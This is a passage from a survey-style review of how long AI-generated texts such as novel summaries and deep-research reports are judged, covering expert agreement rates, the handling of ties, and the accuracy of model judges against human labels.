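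The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and 41 out of 80 before the adviser and 39 after. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random answers afterwards would have looked like an improvement. They finished nearly 9 percentage points ahead of the adviser group, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. The experiment gives some support to the idea that debate can correct false beliefs, but it is weak evidence that debate beats an adviser, and it involved no long text.

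Critiques can also make judges agree without making them more accurate. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to tell whether the critique informed the reviewers or pulled their ratings towards its assessment.

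### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone who gets an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a model's help cause this deference. Participants researched online to check single sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority vote of several people judged 80.6% correctly.

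People judged 71.3% of the 280 sentences the checker was least sure about correctly, compared with 60.5% for the checker. The researchers therefore kept the checker's verdicts for the other sentences and gave people different kinds of help with these 280. When people saw the checker's verdict and its confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they benefited where the checker was right and weren't misled where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. If only the answers to those 280 sentences changed, people must have got about 85% of them right.

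This fits the first debate experiment, in which quotations helped but arguments didn't. The equivalent for a summary of a novel would be to show the annotator the relevant passages and let her decide whether they support the claim. But relevant passages are harder to find in a novel than on the web.

As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and versions that revealed more of the checker's own conclusions made them less accurate. The highlighted hints that Krishna and colleagues tested also saved time only on the first few clauses.

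## Experts choosing between long research reports

Systems that write research reports, often sold as "deep research", search the web or a collection of papers for material on a user's question and combine what they find into a long text with citations. An annotator who doubts a claim in a summary of a novel can look for it in the novel, even if that takes hours, but a research report has no single source text to search. To judge a report's coverage, a person has to know which relevant papers the system missed. Nobody can read all the relevant material beforehand, so researchers usually hire people who already know the field.

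Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how experts choose between shorter texts in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to choose between two answers to a question from Reddit. One to three experts, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field, judged each of the 140 pairs and wrote a paragraph explaining every choice. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and earned $3.25 for it, or $6.50 to $13 an hour.

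Only four of the fields had more than one expert. Agreement between experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. If the two economists chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means they agreed on about 14 of their 20 pairs. With so few pairs, the differences between fields could be due to chance.

The written explanations are more informative. Xu and colleagues compared 50 explanations by experts with 50 by non-experts from an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and non-experts 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the non-experts'. Non-experts relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which people can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups. The comparison is rough because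 the groups had judged different questions.

One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but not at the sides. One answer gave hormonal and environmental causes, and the other gave a single theory. An expert preferred the first but pointed out that both left out genetics. A non-expert could have counted the causes in each answer but would have had no reason to think both were missing a major one.

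Xu and colleagues argue that two experts can disagree without either judging badly. One answer can be more complete but harder to follow than the other, and each expert has to decide how much each quality counts.

### Ranking three reports at a time

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, an Allen Institute for AI study by Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), collected experts' preferences between full research reports. The researchers hired five experts, four of them with PhDs, at an average of $31 an hour. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. The 200 computer science questions came from real users.

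For each question, an expert read reports by three of six systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set of three. The researchers put all the reports in the same format so that layout would not sway them.

A ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and yielded three pairs, so each expert's judgment of a pair cost

$31 × (45/60) / 3 ≈ $7.75 to $31 × (50/60) / 3 ≈ $8.60

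With two experts, the cost comes to between $15.50 and $17.20 per pair. All 600 pairs took 300 to 333 hours and cost roughly $10,000. As with the linked comparisons of book passages, three pairs from one ranking provide somewhat less information than three unrelated pairs would.

For a smaller set of questions, the experts also scored each report on separate qualities before ranking it. This took 90 minutes for three reports and cost $15.50 per pair for a single expert.

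### Counting ties

The two experts gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs. Each pair had three possible answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie), so two people guessing evenly among them would agree a third of the time.

Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other named a winner. In a footnote, they write that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs get half credit. This can't be right as described, because even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would raise agreement from 55% to only 77.5%. The figure would make sense if they gave full credit. In that case, one expert alone called a tie on 27.9% of pairs, and the two named opposite winners on 17.1%.

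| When only one expert calls a tie, count the pair as | Agreement |
|---|---|
| a disagreement | 55.0% |
| half an agreement | about 69% (calculated, if 82.9% is the full-credit figure) |
| an agreement | 82.9% |

The same rankings give 55.0% agreement under the strict rule, which suggests that experts can barely agree about research reports, and 82.9% with full credit for ties, which suggests that they rarely contradict each other. The strict rule treats "A is slightly better" and "they are about equal" as opposites. Full credit is too generous, because an expert who called every pair a tie would agree with everybody. Half credit is easier to interpret, because it gives the agreement to expect if the expert who called the tie had instead picked a report by flipping a coin.

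### What an overall preference doesn't measure

Hwang and colleagues compared the rankings with scores from a model judge. Each score was the average of the model's ratings of a report on four qualities: how many of the necessary points it covered, how many of its paragraphs were relevant, whether its citations supported its claims (citation precision), and whether its claims had supporting citations (citation recall).

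The Kendall correlation between the experts' preferences and the automatic scores was 0.40 for whole systems, of which there were only six, and 0.25 for individual reports. In the final rankings, the experts and the model put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of six systems would agree at least that well about 14% of the time. Three of the four pairs they ordered differently include Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the model ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation rises to 0.70. The researchers suspect that their reformatting made Elicit's reports look worse than its makers intended.

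Experts also scored the separate qualities, which let the researchers test whether an overall preference reflects any of them. The participants were "near experts", who picked questions close to their own field, and "deep experts", who wrote questions about topics they knew well.

| Quality scored by the model | Matches experts' overall preference (near / deep) | Matches experts' own rating of that quality (near / deep) |
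|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% / 25% | 58% / 60% |
| Relevance | 32% / 23% | 43% / 55% |
| Citation precision | 53% / 49% | 50% / 51% |
| Citation recall | 43% / 49% | 63% / 53% |

When the researchers asked experts directly whether a report covered what it should, their answers matched the model's in nearly 60% of pairs. Their overall preferences matched the model's coverage scores in only 25%. So the experts and the model partly agreed on coverage, but the experts often preferred the report that covered less. Ties may account for some of the difference, because a 5-point scale produces many of them and a tie on both sides counts as a match. A correlation that allows for ties was also higher for the direct coverage answers than for overall preferences, at 0.49 versus 0.00 for near experts but only 0.21 versus 0.09 for deep experts.

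A researcher who wants to know which of two systems covers a topic better should ask experts about coverage, not which report they prefer. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to compare whole systems.

The experts' preferences were also tied to different qualities. One expert, called FancyFox in the paper, tended to prefer the reports she had rated highest for relevance and coverage. Another, WoolyCat, put more weight on relevance and on whether claims had supporting citations. Each scored only about 30 pairs this way, so the details of these profiles are uncertain. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from experts having different ideas of what makes a good report.

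### Near experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues found that overall preference matched the model's overall score in 65.0% of pairs for near experts but only 57.3% for deep experts. One might expect the reverse, since people who know a topic better should make fewer mistakes and so agree more with any sound measure of quality. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models can estimate how a general researcher would judge a report, but not how a specialist would.

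The difference is 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. The two groups of judgments also covered different questions, and the mathematician took part only as a deep expert. Another system replaced Elicit in the deep-expert test. That substitution should have raised agreement with the model, if it had any effect.

On relevance, however, deep experts matched the model more often than near experts did. The researchers then showed experts 151 passages on which they and the model had disagreed, along with any reasons the model had given. Experts could keep their own judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own judgment only 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts were more likely to say that either view was reasonable.

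This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the passages aren't independent, because they came from only 20 reports and at most five people. It suggests that someone with general knowledge of the field may see a model's objection as a correction, while a specialist recognises it as one side of an open question. Near experts may also have deferred to a plausible explanation they couldn't check.

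Only one person judged each of these reports, because the researchers gave every expert her own questions, so the results don't show whether deep experts agree more with one another. When a deep expert's judgment differs from the model's, the reason may be her knowledge or her taste. Hwang and colleagues recommend using specialists as judges when the evaluation depends on fine points of content, and near experts when it is meant to represent ordinary users.

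### Reports that are hard to tell apart

Agreement also depended on which systems the researchers compared. The two experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when one report came from the top-ranked system and the other from the lowest-ranked, but on 55.3% when the reports came from the two best systems. The experts and instructions were the same in both cases, so researchers can get much higher agreement by including one bad system.

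Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences to teach a model to write scoring criteria. They chose pairs of reports that were hard to decide between, because a pair with an obvious winner would teach it little. For each question, they generated several reports, discarded those with clear errors or poor organisation, and kept only the two best.

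Their dataset contains 5,651 pairs in Chinese and English. A model wrote the questions from chains of linked facts. One question asks for a study of which real cat breed inspired the Cheshire Cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, along with the breed's usual coat and eye colours. The 16 judges, whom the paper calls experts, had at least a master's degree, but the researchers rotated questions among them instead of matching each question to a specialist. Judges could skip pairs they considered outside their expertise.

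The instructions were much stricter than in the medal rankings. Judges noted what the question asked for, read both reports in full, and reread them side by side before choosing. They considered whether each report answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was. If these criteria conflicted, judges were to prioritize them in that order. New judges had to match the researchers' own choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and the researchers later inserted more such pairs to check them.

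Judges were expected to take 10 to 15 minutes per pair. At that pace, with three judges per pair, the whole dataset would take roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours of judging.

Lv and colleagues did not allow ties because, in pilot studies, ties had been concentrated among borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Instead, each judge had to choose, and the majority of three decided the result. A forced choice hides doubt, but judges could mark their confidence as low, and the researchers used these ratings to find pairs that needed review.

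Two judges agreed on 71.4% of pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Kappa was 0.503 for questions about law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If each side won equally often, the kappas for law and the arts correspond to about 75% and 67% agreement. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to legal claims being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective. The rules were the same for every topic, so this comparison is fairer than one between studies.

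### Judging the logic of a report

In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) instead had judges assess only a report's logic, not whether its facts were right. They divided logic into eight parts, including whether the report takes a clear position, whether its sections fit together, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it gives enough evidence for its claims. Judges chose report A, report B or a tie on each part, then gave an overall verdict.

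A model wrote a guide for each pair of reports. For every part, it gave the judges a specific question, passages to look at, and examples of good and bad reasoning. Judges first checked that the guide made sense and could send it back if it didn't. Three judges compared each pair, drawn from 25 trained annotators who all had at least a master's degree. If there was no majority, a researcher with a PhD decided.

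To test the guides, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators judge 200 pairs under different conditions.

| Guidance | Raw agreement on the overall verdict | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General definitions of the eight parts | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| A guide written for that pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement came from the general definitions, which cost almost nothing to reuse. The guides written for each pair added 3 points.

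Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.67, much more than raw agreement did. Together, the two measures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 53% without guidance and 36% with general definitions, close to the minimum of 33% for three possible answers. The mix of answers must therefore have changed considerably, which accounts for part of the rise in kappa. Annotators without guidance may have nearly always named a winner, while those with guidance called more ties.

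The guides may also have raised agreement without making the verdicts better. They directed the three annotators to the same passages, so all three could miss a flaw elsewhere in the report. The standard for good reasoning in each case also came from the model, and it may not have been sound.

Annotators agreed least about whether a report contradicted itself, with a kappa of 0.42 even with a guide. Zhao and colleagues describe a report on China's social classes that shows why this is hard. It puts 1% of households in one class, 10% in the next, 45% in another and 25% in the lowest. It also puts about 80 million households in a different class, which is another 25% by the report's own numbers. These shares add up to 106%, before counting the richest class. Each figure looks reasonable where it appears, so an annotator has to collect all of them to notice the error.

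The annotators earned about $28 per instance. It isn't clear whether each of the three annotators for a pair received that amount or they shared it. If each received it, a pair cost about $84, and the 1,572 pairs in the dataset cost about $132,000. If they shared it, the total was about $44,000.

### Why the agreement figures can't be ranked

Agreement in these studies ranges from 55.0% to 81.7%, but the studies differ in nearly everything that affects agreement, so the highest agreement does not mean the most reliable design.

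| | Long answers | Medal rankings | Dataset of 5,651 pairs | Logic of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges per pair | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ties | not offered | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| What they compared | people's and a model's answers | six systems of varying quality | the two best reports | reports by four models |
| Guidance | none | own preference | four qualities in a set order | eight parts, with a guide |
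| Raw agreement | not reported | 55.0% | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| Kappa | 0.40 to 0.65 | not reported | 0.428 | 0.71 |

The rule about ties could by itself explain most of the gap between 55.0% and 71.4%. If the medal judges had had to flip a coin instead of calling a tie, they might have agreed on up to 69% of pairs. The true figure would be lower, because their coin flips would sometimes have differed on pairs that both had called ties. But they also had no training on practice pairs and no common order of priorities, either of which might have raised their agreement.

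Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for the difficulty of the pairs or the amount of guidance. Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates from other tests of research systems, including 68% for OpenScholar and 84% for ResearchQA, which each compared three systems. They attribute their own lower figure partly to their rule about ties and partly to comparing six systems, several of similar quality.

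### Mistakes or different values

Experts might disagree because some of them make mistakes. More votes would then help, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Experts might also disagree because they value different things, in which case a majority vote measures only which preference is more common in the group.

*DeepFact* (2026) provides good evidence that experts make mistakes. The researchers recruited people with PhD-level expertise to check claims in research reports about their own specialties. Each had published in the field as first author and chose the reports they were most confident about. On a hidden set of claims with known answers, they were right only 60.8% of the time. The researchers had picked these claims as important and risky, so experts may do better on ordinary ones. But an expert who misjudges many factual claims may prefer the wrong report as a result.

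There is also substantial, though less direct, evidence that experts' values differ. The medal judges favored different qualities, deep experts often called a disagreement subjective, and judges agreed less about the arts than about law. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts should be part of what researchers study, and cites earlier work in which majority voting erased real differences between annotators.

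Some items may also be hard for everyone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined how people and models sort texts into categories. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% where the models disagreed. Agreement among other human coders fell similarly. The difficulty seems to have come more from the texts and the coding rules than from any individual. Sorting a text is a much smaller task than comparing two reports, however, so the same may not hold for reports.

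The agreement rate itself can't settle the question. Two invented cases both produce the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues measured. In one, 82.7% of experts would choose the same report in every pair:

0.827² + 0.173² ≈ 0.714

In the other, all experts agree on 42.8% of pairs and are evenly split on the rest:

0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5 = 0.714

All three judges would agree on about 57% of pairs in either case, so we can't use that figure to tell the two cases apart. If every pair has the same lopsided split, a majority of three picks the more popular report 92% of the time, and more votes would raise that rate. If experts are evenly split on more than half the pairs, the majority on those pairs depends on who happened to judge them, and more votes won't produce a meaningful winner.

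Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model that learns to predict their labels. That is correct if experts are evenly split on many pairs. If experts instead split by the same lopsided margin on every pair, a perfect model could match the majority 92% of the time. Their data probably lie between these cases, and collecting ten votes on each of a few hundred pairs would show roughly where.

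Even ten votes would not show whether the minority was mistaken or wanted something else from a report. Showing experts the same reports again some weeks later would help, because experts who err at random will sometimes contradict themselves, while those with settled preferences usually won't. Repeating 50 of the medal rankings would take one expert about 40 hours and cost roughly $1,200. Someone would also have to check the claims the expert's choices depended on.

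## Replacing the human judge with a model

Paying people to judge long outputs is expensive, and every new system requires new judgments. Kim and colleagues paid about $1.65 per claim to readers who already knew the novels, and all five models they compared have since been replaced by newer ones. *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, used models to check answers for factual consistency. This cost about 1.6 cents per question with GPT-5.4 and 3.2 cents with GPT-5.5. The tasks are different, but the readers cost 50 to 100 times as much per claim as the models did per question.

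Researchers usually show that a model judges well by comparing its verdicts with people's. This is circular, because one reason to use a model is that people find long documents hard to judge. If the annotators don't notice that a summary of the governess novel leaves out her false name, a model that flags the omission scores lower than one that misses it.

### Results from 2024

Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of the *FABLES* claims. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

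F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model had an F1 of 58.2 out of 100 on unfaithful claims when it was given the whole book and graded against the readers' labels. A model could get about that score by catching 58% of the unfaithful claims with 58% of its rejections correct, or by catching 82% with only 45% correct. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because readers marked only 8% of the claims unfaithful. A model that accepted every claim would be 92% accurate but catch no errors.

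In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. A judge that accepts every summary scores 50%, and no automatic method scored above 70%. The stories are short, so length can't have been the main difficulty.

The task was hard for people too. On the same measure, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions scored 71%, and those who checked each sentence scored 79%. The scoring favored the second group, because the researchers counted as unfaithful every summary that group flagged.

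### Judging outputs of 9,000 tokens

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on much longer texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, worked solutions and medical reviews. The outputs average 9,250 tokens, or about 7,000 words. None of the tasks involves comparing a summary with its source text, so the results apply mainly to judging reports.

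Each model judged the outputs without aids, with a rubric (a list of criteria), with a reference (such as an expert's report or a correct answer), and with both a rubric and a reference. Accuracy is mostly the share of pairs on which the model and the human judges had the same preference. The averages below exclude creative writing, which had no references.

| Judge | Output alone | With rubric | With reference | With both |
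|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning first | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning first | 47.4% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |

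Average accuracy over all models and settings, with creative writing included where possible, was 56.4%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because a judge that gives two reports the same score is wrong whenever people preferred one. Refusals and inputs too long for the model also count as wrong. Ties and failures don't explain every low result, because GPT-5.2's ranking of surveys by content tended to run opposite to the experts'.

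References seem to help, raising average accuracy by 6 points. Most of that gain comes from the worked solutions, where the judge only has to check whether the final answer matches the reference. Accuracy on those rose from 55% to 82%, while the other tasks in the table gained about 2 points on average. Rubrics helped most with one set of Chinese research reports, raising average accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they lowered accuracy on the medical reviews.

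The order of the outputs affected some model judges' choices. When the researchers swapped the two texts in a creative writing pair, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 79% of cases, compared with 11% for Kimi-K2.6. Longer outputs were harder to judge in some datasets but not in others.

One failure of model judges resembles the human preference for longer answers. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens on simulation software but only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

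The human scores in LongJudgeBench vary in reliability. Eight graduate students judged every pair of medical reviews. For the 640 research reports that the researchers collected themselves, two annotators scored each report, with a third if they differed widely. The annotation cost about $2,260, or less than $1.80 per score, and each report takes roughly half an hour to read, so some annotators may have skimmed. The model judges were least accurate on these reports, at 45%, but it is unclear from the figures how much of their disagreement with the annotators was the annotators' fault.

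### Finding errors in long novels

*LongNovel* is closer to the problem of judging book summaries. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese novels and English books, and half of the summaries contain errors. The judge is given a passage and its summary and classifies the summary as accurate or inaccurate. The table gives balanced accuracy for four passage lengths.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
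|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar examples | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

The paper reports a general decline as passages get longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows none. Each of the two greatest lengths has only 100 summaries, so DeepSeek's score of 83% at 100,000 tokens has a 95% interval of 75% to 90%. Combining its verdicts with those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than using DeepSeek alone. Some judges rejected accurate paraphrases, or reported an error and then offered a "correction" identical to the original sentence.

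A balanced accuracy of 83% looks like a large advance on the F1 of 58.2 from 2024, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Suppose a judge rejects 83% of unfaithful claims and wrongly rejects 17% of the others. If 8% of the claims are unfaithful, as in *FABLES*, its precision is

(0.08 × 0.83) / (0.08 × 0.83 + 0.92 × 0.17) ≈ 0.30

and its F1 is only about 44. Seven in ten of its objections would be false alarms. A judge can do well on a test in which half the summaries are wrong and still be of little use on summaries that are mostly right.

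Models also produced most of the answer key. People wrote and revised the Chinese chapter summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed those for each passage into one summary. Other models created some of the faulty summaries by inserting errors on instruction, such as a wrong name or an invented event. Three models wrote the remaining summaries, and two model judges labeled them, with a third making the final decision. Chen and colleagues criticize another benchmark for this kind of labeling, because a judge may score well by sharing the labelers' biases.

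Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries, with an agreement of 0.902. They saw each faulty summary next to an accurate counterpart, which showed them where to look, so 0.902 doesn't measure how well people would do the models' task. Qwen3-8B's large gain from training may come from learning to compare a summary with a novel or from learning what inserted errors look like. At 16,000 tokens, training without the inserted errors raised its score by only about 1 point, while training with them raised it by about 20.

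### Checking one passage at a time

A model judge can also avoid reading the long text, much as the annotators in the OpenAI book project did. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, divided 16 recent novels into passages of 4,000 tokens. For each passage, GPT-4o listed key facts at three levels (the central theme, supporting ideas and small details), then wrote questions answerable from the passage. The models under test received the entire novel and answered each question with a short summary.

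In HAMLET, GPT-4o judges a summary using only the passage and its key facts. Coverage is the share of key facts that appear in the summary, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that the passage supports. The researchers compared HAMLET with the consensus of three graduate students on 600 judgments of coverage and 600 of faithfulness.

| Judge | Text provided | Accuracy on key facts | Accuracy on faithfulness |
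|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one passage | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | one passage | 94.3% | 64.3% |
| Majority of three Mechanical Turk workers | one passage | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| An earlier GPT-4o method | whole novel | not tested | 52.9% |

GPT-4o scored 24 points higher than the crowd workers on faithfulness. The workers' low accuracy isn't surprising, given that Mechanical Turk workers in *STORYSUMM* accepted nearly every summary. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than the crowd workers on faithfulness, so the result depends on using a strong enough model.

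Deng and colleagues say the system cuts costs by up to 25 times compared with the earlier automatic method, not with human judges. Their dollar figures, $10.50 and $0.53, give a reduction of about 20 times.

The judge also can't check a summary against anything outside the passage. If the question concerns chapter 2 and the summary correctly adds something from chapter 30, that sentence counts as unfaithful because the passage doesn't support it. If the graduate students also worked from the passage, they would have marked it the same way. The method that read the whole novel could then have lost points for correct statements, which may explain part of its 52.9%.

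Coverage has a similar limit, because the passage doesn't show which details, such as the initials on the governess's trunk, matter later in the book. The graduate students confirmed about 96% of GPT-4o's decisions to keep or discard a key fact, but they were checking facts already on the list, so this is little evidence about what GPT-4o left off it. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it ranked first for faithfulness and for the average of the two scores. It may deserve that ranking, but it was judged on questions and key facts that it wrote itself.

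*LongSumEval* (2026) also scores summaries with questions. A summary has good coverage if it contains the answers to important questions about the source, and it is consistent if the source supports its claims. The questions can reveal omissions, as the human-written ones in LCFO did, but only if they cover the missing content. The system also turns failed questions into feedback, which a model uses to revise the summary. A higher score on the same questions is then weak evidence that the summary has improved, as a rising reward-model score was for summaries of Reddit posts.

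### Predicting which text people prefer

Other researchers test whether models can predict which of two texts people prefer overall. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and tested model judges on a sample of them. GPT-4o matched the human choice 69.4% of the time, or 69.8% when it had definitions of nine qualities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and a simple statistical model that only weighted scores for those nine qualities each matched it about 68% of the time. These language models are no longer the strongest, and the differences in the results are small enough to be due to chance.

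About 70% of the sample comes from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so no fixed group of judges produced these numbers. The dataset labels a later comment as the preferred answer if it has a higher score than an earlier one, because the later comment had less time to collect votes. A label may reflect a few voters or many, and nobody knows whether they read both answers.

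In the statistical model, coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41, while factual accuracy had 0.05. These weights depend on how well software measured each quality, so they only suggest what voters reward. But if voters seldom reward accuracy, checking facts carefully will do little to help a judge match their votes. GPT-4o also differed from people in a familiar way, choosing the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements with them.

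*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement with human preferences. Its system uses GPT-5.5 to score two research reports against criteria that people have reviewed, compare the reports passage by passage, and send important claims to a second model for checking. It agreed with the human judge on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86.25%. It missed all seven pairs that the judge called ties and agreed on 69 of the other 73.

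All 80 human choices came from one reviewer, who was on the project team. The agreement figure therefore measures how well the system predicts one person, and there was no second reviewer whose predictions could be compared with the system's. The reports also came from systems that varied widely in quality, so many of the choices were easy. GPT-5.5 matched 67 of the 80 choices just by reading both reports and picking one, and the more elaborate procedure matched two more.

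The procedure isn't cheap either. Evaluating 360 reports used at least 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the quality of the labels as well as on the judge. Suppose there are two possible answers, the judge is right with probability a, the label is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

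agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If a judge is scored by how often it agrees with annotators' labels, and those labels are right 85% of the time, a perfect judge scores 85% and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. A judge that makes exactly the annotators' mistakes scores 100%, though it is right only 85% of the time. So above a certain point, a higher score may mean the judge has learned the annotators' habits.

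A judge that agreed with the final *STORYSUMM* labels on all 96 summaries would have matched the first group of annotators on only 71 of them, or 74%. If the researchers had stopped after that group, the judge's labels on the other 25 would have looked like false alarms.

Researchers often compare a model judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, and accept the judge if the two are close. This comparison is easy to get wrong. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three undergraduates scored coverage for 240 items. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78, and the model's scores correlated with their average at 0.71, which the paper calls comparable to the lower end of human agreement.

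But an average of three people is steadier than one person, and so easier to match. If a fourth annotator agreed with the three as well as they did with one another (0.756 on average), her correlation with their average would be about

0.756 / √((1 + 2 × 0.756) / 3) ≈ 0.83

The model's 0.71 is clearly lower. A fair test would compare the model with each person separately, or leave one person out and compare both that person and the model with the rest.

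A model can agree with human labels more closely than the annotators agree with each other, because the labels combine several people's judgments. In *DocScope*, annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, while the best model judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, had a kappa of 0.88 with the final human labels. On the Chinese reports in LongJudgeBench, model judges with rubrics matched the average of three experts 71% of the time, while the experts' reported agreement was 68%. Neither result shows that the models judge better than a person.

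### When the label is wrong

When a model disagrees with a label, at least one of them is wrong. Someone has to recheck the example to find out which, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model, as Nahum and colleagues did. Rechecking disagreements still misses mistakes that the models and the annotators share.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues used model judges as evidence that summary labels were too lenient. To check the judges, they had one person label 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts or the original labels. The judges disagreed with this person on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers also calculated how often a judge could be wrong before their conclusion failed. The limit was 17.5% on one dataset, 32.2% on another, and just under 50% on the other two, and every judge stayed within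 it.

This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the argument still depends on human labels, all from one person. However, judging a sentence is easier than judging a whole summary, and the judges only need to be good enough to support the conclusion.

The judgments of a person who never checked the facts can't be used to test whether a model checked them correctly. In CompareDR, the reviewer received the question and the two reports. The system's overall agreement with the reviewer was 69 of 80 pairs whether or not the scoring included the results of the source checks. We can't tell from this figure whether the checks found nothing that mattered or found errors that the reviewer had missed.

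Researchers can test a model judge without relying on preferences by changing a text in a known way. Wu and colleagues made better, worse, and different but equally good versions of 40 reports, and people confirmed the results. With a DeepSeek model as the judge, their system recognised 32 of 40 improvements and 26 of 39 neutral changes, but only 19 of 40 declines. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same reports to choose the cutoff for a tie.

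Planted flaws test only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Swapping names, for example, would not produce a summary like the one in which a murderer "dreams of finding love".

Agreement between human and model judges is more convincing when the models are likely to be biased toward the opposite verdict. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, models judged summaries by people and by models, including their own. Like the human judges, all of them rated the human-written summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, which a preference for their own writing can't explain. For coherence and conciseness, the model judges rated several models' summaries as highly as the human-written ones or slightly higher, so a preference for their own style is harder to rule out.
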